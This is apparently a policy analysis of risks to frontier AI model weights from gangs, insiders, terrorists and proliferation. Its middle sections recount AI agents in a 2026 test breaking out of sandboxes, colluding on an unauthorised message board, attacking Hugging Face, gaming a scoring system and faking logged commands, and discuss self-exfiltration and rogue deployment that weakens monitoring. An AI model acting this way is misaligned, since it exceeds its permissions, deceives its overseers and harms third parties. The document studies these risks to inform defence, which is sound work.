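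A developer that detects one attempted theft can fix the flaw before the next, but attackers who share tools and passwords can make later attempts more likely to succeed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors* (2026), the group behind the Mistral theft, which Google tracks as UNC6780, sells stolen AI credentials to other criminals and has released its malware for anyone to use. Several developers may also depend on the same software, so one poisoned package could expose them all.

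The 64 percent figure therefore only illustrates why a small risk per attempt can be misleading. A real estimate would require data on how often gangs try to reach frontier weights and how often they get close, and nobody has published either number.

### Whether AI makes weak attackers strong

RAND sorted attackers by their people, skills, time and money, and AI can make all four go further. RAND gave OC2, its class for individual professional hackers, a budget of up to $10,000. At a 97 percent discount, the steepest on the market, $10,000 buys AI access that would cost a legitimate customer about $333,000. That is a third of the top budget for OC3, the next class up. The accounts may not last, but the comparison shows how a budget limit set in 2024 can go out of date.

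Criminals have already started to benefit from AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, reports the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In another case, an attacker who had already got into a company's cloud account used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to create a team of AI agents. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents helped compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without the attacker's help.

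Sysdig's claim that an AI agent carried out a JadePuffer extortion operation from start to finish does not necessarily contradict Google, which said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks in the wild. Google's report covered April to June, and Sysdig published its finding in July. The agent succeeded against neglected servers with known flaws, one dating from 2021. Sysdig's researchers point out that agents can try every old flaw with almost no effort, which increases the risk to companies that don't update their software. The operation is much weaker evidence of a risk to a frontier developer.

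The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on harder tasks in simulated computer networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. A model that can do this even some of the time could replace much of the skilled work in a long intrusion. But each round had only ten attempts, so the improvement could be chance. The network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A frontier developer would have people watching for intruders, and if it followed Brundage's advice, it would also limit how fast data could leave.

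AI is also less useful for some of the attacks on RAND's list. It can help a small gang find flaws and write convincing messages, but it doesn't give the gang an insider on the developer's staff or a way into the building. The evidence so far supports moving some attackers from OC2 towards OC3, at least for attacks on software, but it doesn't show that gangs can now do what RAND expected of state agencies. Banerjee thinks AI is very unlikely to enable weak groups to steal frontier weights, though he accepts that it could if attackers gain a very large advantage over defenders.

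Defenders can use AI too. Nevo doubts they will keep up without outside help, because an attacker can use a new tool immediately, while a company usually has to test and approve it before installing it on critical systems.

### Whether companies already have enough reason to protect weights

Nevo argues that a company will spend too little on preventing theft of its weights, because its own losses are only part of the total harm. This answers the objection that government involvement is unnecessary because companies already protect their valuable property.

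Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost business and cost other people $800 million in fraud and hacking. A $50 million security measure would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The measure is worth only $20 million to the developer (10 percent of $200 million), so the developer won't buy it. But it is worth $100 million to the developer and everyone else combined, which is twice what it costs.

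The strength of this argument depends on the thief's motive. A ransom or a copycat product mainly hurts the developer, which therefore has a strong incentive to prevent such thefts itself. If a gang uses the model for fraud, most of the victims are people outside the company. The argument for government action is therefore strongest for hacking and fraud, although these are also the crimes for which criminals currently have the most alternatives to stealing weights. Extortion can also harm outsiders if the gang publishes the model.

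The costs of LLMjacking are already divided in a similar way. According to Infor.pl, the cloud provider treats the attacker's calls as normal use and bills the customer. Unless the provider waives the charges, it gets paid for the stolen computing, and the customer has the stronger financial reason to stop the theft.

Nevo's other point, about competition, supports a common standard, because every company would then bear the cost at the same time. The standard would have to cover foreign competitors, or at least not slow American companies so much that they lost their lead.

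Companies have some reason to care about harm to outsiders, because a developer whose stolen model enabled a wave of fraud could face lawsuits, lose customers and attract stricter regulation. Nevo infers underinvestment mainly from what companies have publicly promised, such as Google DeepMind's plan for SL2, and a company may do more than it promises. But a company that stopped at SL2 would be vulnerable to the better-organised gangs described here.

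## Leaks by insiders and escape by the AI system itself

Employees, contractors and suppliers who already have access to a developer's systems can skip much of what an outside thief has to do. The same may be true of the AI models that developers run on their own networks. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk and thought developers should put significant effort into reducing it. Besides being bribed or blackmailed, staff can plug in a device, share a password or copy weights to a less secure place, so insiders figure in many of RAND's nine categories of attack. Companies don't always plan for this. Anthropic, for example, left sophisticated insiders out of the attackers that its 2025 security standard was meant to stop.

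### Why insiders take things

Some insiders sell what they take. A gang, a rival company or a foreign government may offer more than an employee earns, and the employee needs no hacking skill to accept. The US government looks for susceptibility to such offers when it decides who may see classified information. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists unpaid debts, gambling problems and wealth beyond a person's known income among the warning signs.

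An employee who is loyal to the company and has no wish to harm anyone can still hand over the weights under threat, and may get nothing in return. The clearance guidelines cover both conduct that somebody could use for blackmail and close contacts abroad through whom a government could apply pressure.

Neither kind of check is much use against somebody who leaks on principle. An employee who believes that powerful models should belong to everyone might put the weights online for free. That person needs no buyer, may have no debts, and may accept the risk of prison. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous is less likely to leak the weights, because publishing them would spread the danger and leaking internal documents would be a better way to make the point.

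Other insiders take their work to a new employer. They may hardly think of it as theft, especially if they wrote the code themselves.

Insiders can leak secrets through carelessness. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains an example from outside the company. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The agents then used some of the credentials to attack Hugging Face.

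A bribed or coerced employee might be working for China, but one who leaks the weights out of idealism, while changing jobs or through carelessness may have no foreign ties. A company that screened its staff only for links to China would miss these leaks, as well as a sale of the weights by an employee to an American buyer.

Defences against insiders overlap with defences against outsiders. RAND points out that reducing insider risk also reduces the risk from hackers who pose as employees or take over their devices. A hacker with a stolen login has the same permissions as its owner, so limiting what each employee can do also limits the hacker.

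### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Both leaks that RAND counts began with people who had received the weights legitimately. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent.

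With BitTorrent, downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept spreading. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops. The person who posted the link was anonymous, so their motive is unknown. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

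In January 2024, a user posted a leaked Mistral model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of an unpublished Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had built from Llama 2, and the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. A watermark may help a developer trace the source of a leak, but it can't undo the leak. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and jokingly suggested that the user credit Mistral.

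Meta and Mistral had already sent the weights of these models to other organisations, so better protection on their own servers would not have prevented either leak. The leaks are therefore weak evidence about companies that keep their weights to themselves. They are more relevant to developers that let customers run a model on the customers' own machines, one of the five settings in which RAND thinks weights need protection. In that setting, a customer's staff are insiders too, although the developer doesn't hire or supervise them.

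Neither leak led to a known disaster, but both models were weak by today's standards, and Meta later gave away a better one. The cases are good evidence that a leak is permanent, but we can learn little from them about how much harm one could do.

### Employees accused of taking AI secrets

Court cases give a better idea of what employees take when they leave. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models, sold about $7 million in company shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor. xAI also sued OpenAI. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that suit because xAI had not described misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

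The unproven complaint against Li concerns trade secrets and an American rival, and the publicly reported claims involve neither a stolen weight file nor a foreign government.

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose conviction Senators Banks and Grassley cited in their letter to AI companies, is a contrasting case. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied more than a thousand pages to a personal account while building ties with Chinese technology companies. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that connects them into supercomputers, not model weights.

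Ding may have been able to continue for so long partly because a thousand pages take up almost no space compared with a weight file. The two cases make it quite plausible that an insider would take weights, though neither insider did. They also can't show how often insiders steal, because a company can only sue the people it catches.

### How a model can resemble an insider

An AI system that copies out its own weights, which is called self-exfiltration, would start from a position similar to a disgruntled engineer's. Developers give models accounts, tools and computers to write software and run experiments. An AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) could therefore resemble the insiders in RAND's class OC3, who have few resources but significant access.

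A model does not automatically have access to the file that contains its own weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that when one of the company's models takes an action in training or testing, such as editing a document, the action often runs in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model can reach. To copy itself, the model would have to get out of the sandbox, find where the company stores the weights and get permission to read them. It would then have to move a very large file without being stopped and find enough computing power elsewhere to run it. An employee who wanted to help could let it skip several of these steps.

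In some ways a model is a more dangerous insider than a person. Hundreds of copies can work at once without sleep, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. But the company can switch a model off and can often read the reasoning it writes out as it works, neither of which it can do with an employee.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes without direct internet access and reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models were capable of. Hundreds of agents were working on separate tasks, and OpenAI intended them to stay isolated from one another. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of what followed.

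The trouble began with a shared login that OpenAI had given the agents for an internal service used to download software packages. In May, during earlier training, agents started using the service to leave notes for one another, which didn't require exploiting any flaw. Later they found flaws in it that gave them administrator rights and a way onto the internet. An employee who misuses a company account before looking for ways to get more access would follow much the same path.

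Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarizes an investigation by two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into its production servers, where they obtained credentials and some private data. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

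When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack, it said the models were after the test solutions. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scoring system worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. That goal is very different from escape, and a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer would not have improved their scores. The incident is therefore much better evidence that models can get out of a sandbox than that they will try to copy themselves.

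The agents also sometimes behaved like people under pressure from colleagues. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. If so, an outsider who got a message to them might be able to recruit them, much as Lapsus$ tried to recruit employees.

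OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face, although there had been earlier signs. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to one of the hacking tests but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

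### Whether any weights left OpenAI

OpenAI has not reported that any weights left the company. In its account of the intrusion, it describes agents taking credentials, data and code, but not weights. However, OpenAI does not explicitly say in its public summary that no weights left, or whether the agents ever came close to any.

The most worrying activity for weight security came after the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents gained full administrator access to a group of connected research computers that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. They also obtained credentials for the service where OpenAI kept its cloud secrets. Some of these agents, running on a different unreleased model, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, much as someone could use a working password left by a departing employee.

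Administrator access to one cluster does not necessarily include access to the weights, which a company may store elsewhere under separate controls. The file's size would also have been an obstacle, since a two-terabyte weight file is about 2,700 times as large as a 731-megabyte file that the agents downloaded from Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood can't settle the matter because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which excludes the days when agents had the deepest access to OpenAI's own network. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the days that matter most to weight security.

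OpenAI's response shows how hard it can be to keep track of weights. By July 23 it had reported shutting down the family of models responsible and locking down their weights. But on July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family. It also had to remove copies from the places where researchers had been using them. An insider, whether a person or an AI system, might have reached any of those copies.

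An AI system might escape its developer's control without moving its weights. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, worries about a "rogue deployment", in which agents secretly keep running on the AI company's own computers. She was one of the investigators, but the essay gives her personal view. She thinks agents will probably be capable of this within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, the rogue agents might gain control over how it developed its next models. Limiting how fast data can leave the building would not prevent this.

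Cotra's forecast involves several steps that nobody has observed. As she acknowledges, these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. But they did try to hide their cheating from the scoring system. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records changed the logs its own monitors see, while Cotra says that agents did affect the investigators' logs in places. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a company that wants to rule out self-exfiltration can't rely only on what an agent appears to have done.

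### Self-replication tests

Besides its simulated hacking tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves. The tasks include obtaining weights, getting money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. In December 2025 AISI reported that the best models' success rate on these tests had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

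AISI carried out these tests in controlled settings, and it cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. A model in the outside world would have to complete the steps one after another without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success and none affecting the others, the chance of completing all four would be

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

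The calculation only shows why a model can score high on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole process. The 13 percent figure is not an estimate for any model, because real steps are not independent and an agent that fails may be able to try again.

The events of July 2026 weaken AISI's caveat. OpenAI's agents carried out a long series of steps on real systems, and the company did not understand what they were doing until days after the attack. The agents also used other people's accounts and computers to store files and relay traffic, which a model trying to copy itself would have to do. They did not have to move a file the size of a frontier model or find the chips to run one, and those may be the hardest parts. So it is no longer safe to assume that the best models cannot exfiltrate themselves, but nobody has publicly shown a model doing it with frontier weights from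 start to finish.

### The cost to research and trust

Strict controls on insiders can slow research and make employees feel like suspects. Government security clearances show how intrusive such controls can be. Walsh and colleagues list 13 areas that the clearance guidelines cover, including debts, drinking, drug use, sexual behaviour, mental health and relationships with foreign citizens. Officials must consider the whole person, and no single problem leads to automatic rejection, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An AI company that copied this system would have to investigate many of its researchers this closely. It would also face the problem Brundage raised, that AI companies depend on many non-citizens.

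Such vetting would also be an imperfect defence. It is better at finding people open to bribery or blackmail than idealists whose private lives raise no concerns, and it cannot reliably predict who will take files to a new job in three years.

Distrust can weaken security, because a company depends on employees to report what they see. Somebody at OpenAI noticed the agents' odd behaviour in May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the message board. More background checks would not have solved this. RAND recommends a programme for reporting security risks alongside its measures against insiders, and employees are more likely to use one if they don't expect to be punished for reporting.

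The objection is much weaker against controls that apply only to the weights. RAND considers it critical to reduce the number of people with authorised access to them. Few people need to handle the weights, so preventing everyone else from copying them takes little time and implies no judgement of anyone's character. It also protects the employees without access, because there is less reason to bribe or threaten them.

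AI agents are harder to restrict without slowing research, because the risk comes from ordinary research work. OpenAI said in July that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. By the end of August, some research was only slowly resuming, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research." Such delays would matter to a company in a close race with its competitors.

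But these were emergency measures, taken after weaker controls had failed. Routine precautions might have been less disruptive. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what had gone wrong. The company also found that agents in these tests could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Neither precaution would have required OpenAI to investigate its employees or stop its research.

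## Misuse of stolen weights by terrorists

A terrorist group might want to use a model to help it kill as many people as possible. The terrorism argument for guarding weights is mostly about biological weapons, because a disease could spread far beyond where a small group released it.

In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could dramatically change the capabilities of people who want to use biological agents as weapons, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report on the Guardian's coverage. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) says that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. The attack could still be very unlikely, and stealing weights may not change the odds much.

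### From theft to attack

For stolen weights to lead to an attack, a terrorist group has to get the weights, run the model, remove its safeguards, get help from it that makes a real difference, and then carry out the attack.

Terrorists could plausibly steal model weights, but there is little evidence for this. RAND put well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same class of attacker as criminal syndicates. However, the publicly known thefts of AI models and code mostly point to gangs and insiders, and none has a known link to terrorism. A terrorist group could also buy the weights from a thief, or download them if the thief published them.

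Running the model takes many chips at once. A group could rent them or use a hacked cloud account, as criminals already do, but either would leave traces. Alternatively, someone in a permissive country might host an unrestricted copy and sell access, and then the group would need only an account.

The evidence is strongest that the safeguards can be removed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it trivial and cheap to do this with several open-weight models. There is no obvious reason this would be much harder with a stolen model, unless its developer had kept dangerous material out of the training data.

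Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The evidence on uplift is mixed, and the last step, the attack itself, is mostly assumed. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process. The attackers would still have to obtain materials, make and test a weapon, and use it, and they could fail or get caught at any point.

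Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, point out that al-Qa'ida invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability. It may have lacked expertise that a model could now supply, but it may also have lacked things no model can supply, such as materials and skilled laboratory workers.

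### How much risk a theft adds

Even if a stolen model would help terrorists, the theft matters only to the extent that they couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. For a group that is determined to attack,

added risk = chance the weights reach the group × (chance of success with them − chance of success with the best alternative).

The best alternative might be an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or a hosted model the group has jailbroken. The numbers below are invented and only show how much the answer depends on the alternative.

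| | Good alternative | Poor alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the weights reach the group | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the weights | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of success with the best alternative | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Added risk | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 0.25% (1 in 400) |

The stolen model is equally useful in both cases, but the theft adds five times as much risk when the alternative is poor. So a test showing that a model could help terrorists doesn't show that stealing it would make an attack much more likely.

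Even a small chance of an attack can justify precautions if the attack would kill enough people. For example, an added 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths.

Guerra's results suggest that open-weight models would give terrorists a good alternative to stealing weights. Her team found that the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and she says many capable actors could obtain an open-weight model and strip its safeguards. But open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months, so a stolen copy of a new model might have abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

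A hosted model would suit terrorists less well than stolen weights, because its developer monitors how it is used. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found five cases of scientists, in countries it did not name, trying to use Claude for research that may have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. Some of them looked for ways around the restrictions. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts it caught misusing Claude and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody monitors a stolen copy in this way, but nobody monitors an open-weight model this way either, so stolen weights have this advantage only over hosted models.

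### The trial with novices

The best public evidence on uplift is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which made them somewhat more like stolen copies.

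Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do them. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance.

But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the participants' odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

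After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn from a video than from text.

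This comparison probably overstates what terrorists would gain by stealing model weights. The control group had no AI, but terrorists without stolen weights could still use an open-weight model. A stolen model would have given less uplift over the best model people could already download than over the internet alone.

The trial could also underestimate the danger from current models. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and a group with a trained biologist might get more out of them than undergraduates who had four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a terrorist group would have to set up its own and acquire the materials.

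### What Anthropic found about its own models

Much of the public evidence about newer models comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of whether its model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models do help novices, but it is a sensible reason for caution.

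Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two products that run on the same weights. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards, some of which are removed in Mythos 5, the version for selected partners. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier detects a risky biology question to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. Somebody who stole the weights would get the stronger model's answers, so theft could significantly help a group that could otherwise only use an account.

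Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It says that it is hard to be fully confident about the CB-1 judgement, and that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Anthropic reached the same overall classification for Claude Opus 5 in July and, with some uncertainty, for Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged that the weaker Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

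Part of the evidence about Mythos 5 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Only three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such an expert did better than every team with one. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. The results suggest that the model can make up for missing expertise, although six teams are too few to show how often.

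In another test, closer to the terrorism argument, five three-person teams, each including a biologist, used the model to plan a catastrophic attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. Nobody tested whether the model's biological designs would work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic's later CB-2 judgement also depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests.

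These findings raise more concern about skilled groups than about untrained ones. In Anthropic's chemical tests, people with more expertise got more out of the model. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it, and that she is most concerned about organisations and states that already have scientists and laboratories. Anthropic describes a highly sophisticated state as the actor that might steal weights to gain Mythos 5's biological abilities, though it did not think such states were prioritising this. Its warning about well-resourced actors therefore supports guarding weights against states at least as much as against terrorists. The CB-1 judgement is more relevant to a small terrorist group, but it is partly a precaution.

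### The counter-terrorism benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using technology, published the first results of a test of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift, which here meant more help than a competent person could find by searching the web. The grades were based on the text alone, and nobody tested whether the responses would help a person complete an attack.

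The result concerns models' guardrails, not the theft of their weights. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the same user claimed to be a researcher. Each request was a single message with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt, so a persistent user might have got more help. In later results, three in five models failed the organisation's safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

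These failures mostly weaken the case for guarding weights. If terrorists can already get help by asking a public model, they gain less from a stolen one. In the formula, weak guardrails raise the chance of success with the best alternative. The benchmark is a better argument for improving safeguards on models the public can already use.

Two models in the test, which had already lost their safety training, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. This gives an idea of how often a stolen model would comply once someone had removed its refusals, but a model that complies can still give bad advice. Both were modified open-weight models that anyone could download, so a group that only wanted a compliant model would not need to steal one.

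### Whether terrorists would bother to steal weights

Terrorists usually have easier options than hacking a frontier developer. Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorist groups have historically favoured cheap, reliable tools that are easy to get and adapt. They rarely innovate at the frontiers of knowledge. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source AI, and that the effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

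Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't show that AI made the attacks possible. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), a summary of an event by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that terrorists are increasingly using language models for weapons development and attack planning. Models below the frontier may be good enough for much of this. Securing frontier weights would do little to prevent terrorists from using AI for propaganda, translation and research on targets, because these tasks don't require the best models.

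The argument for securing weights against terrorists depends on rare but extreme attacks. Broekaert and Clarke, in a study of Islamic State, find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately increases the severity of likelier ones. Glazzard and colleagues warn that preparing for hypothetical catastrophes takes money and attention away from other counterterrorism work. They also think hostile states and organised criminals could do far more damage with AI than terrorists could, and are more likely to.

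This objection is weaker when the developer pays for the security, because that money would not otherwise go to the police or intelligence services. It is stronger against public spending on something like Nevo's data centres, if terrorism is the main reason for building them. Guerra's team recommends several defences against a biological attack, including better safeguards on models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection and a rapid response. Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker whichever model they used, even if they used none. A government worried mainly about biological terrorism could reasonably fund screening before more secure data centres.

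### One theft could serve every group

If an extortion gang or an idealistic employee published stolen weights, every terrorist group could get a copy without hacking anyone. Terrorists who prefer cheap and simple tools would no longer have that reason to ignore the model, since somebody else would already have done the difficult work of stealing it.

Publication also multiplies the risk. Suppose that there are 20 groups capable of using the model and a 5 percent chance that a thief publishes it. If the stolen model raises each group's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, as in the invented case with a poor alternative, the expected number of extra attacks is

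0.05 × 20 × 0.025 = 0.025, or one in 40.

If the thief instead sold the weights to only one group, the figure would be one in 800. There may be far fewer than 20 such groups, because many terrorists don't want to cause mass casualties with disease and most have no laboratory.

This is a good answer to the objection that terrorists lack the skill to steal weights. Their own hacking ability becomes almost irrelevant, and a developer can reduce the risk from terrorism by stopping gangs and careless or idealistic employees. It doesn't answer the objection that terrorists already have alternatives. If they have the good alternative from the earlier example, the gain is only half a percentage point, and the expected number of extra attacks falls from 1/40 to 1/200.

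The advantage from stolen weights might also be temporary. If an equally capable open-weight model came out six months later, the theft would have given terrorists a six-month head start. That might matter little to a group that needed years to prepare, since it could begin with a weaker model and switch to the newer one later. The theft would matter much more if developers decided that models with such abilities were too dangerous to publish, because terrorists might then have no other way to get one.

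## Spread of the weights to any actor

The proliferation argument applies no matter who steals the weights, whereas the arguments about China, gangs, insiders and terrorists each concern a particular kind of thief. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors. Copying weights costs almost nothing, nobody can recall the copies, and the first thief may pass them on. Every extra holder might misuse the model, run it carelessly or lose it to another thief.

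The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The accompanying Code of Practice covers insiders and self-exfiltration as well as outside attackers.

### The first thief and the last user

A hacking tool has already spread in this way. The NSA reportedly developed EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of it and published it in April 2017. In May it helped spread WannaCry, an attack that disabled computers in British hospitals, and in June it helped spread NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Because the tool was already public, neither country needed to break into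 the NSA to get it.

Frontier weights would probably spread more slowly than EternalBlue, which was tiny and ran on an ordinary computer. A frontier model takes up terabytes and needs many chips at once to run. Fewer people could therefore use a copy, but those without the chips could still store it, sell it or pass it on.

The number of holders matters because each of them can be robbed too. Suppose that every holder has a 10 percent chance each year of losing a copy to somebody else, independently of the others. With one holder, the chance of a further leak that year is 10 percent. With five holders, it is

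1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and it may be too low for the extra holders, since a gang is unlikely to guard the weights as carefully as the developer did.

Each additional holder of the weights also adds a risk of accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had staff and software to watch them. Someone running a stolen copy would probably have less of both, and no duty to tell anyone if they lost control of the agents.

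The weakest part of the argument is counting all holders equally, since a copy held by the British government is much less worrying than one held by a terrorist group. But even a fairly harmless first thief adds some risk, because nobody can control where a stolen copy goes next.

### Russia, North Korea and US allies

States other than China also have reasons to steal weights. North Korea may have the simplest motive, because it funds its government partly by hacking. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A model that is very good at finding software flaws would help it commit more such thefts. North Koreans have also used false identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies, and North Korea could place an insider at an AI company the same way.

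Russia has shown that it can hack a large American technology company. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service had read its senior executives' emails, and in March it said they had also accessed some of its source code. Russia may lack the chips to sell access to a stolen model at a profit, as Banerjee argues, but it would need far fewer chips to use the model against a few targets in Ukraine or Europe.

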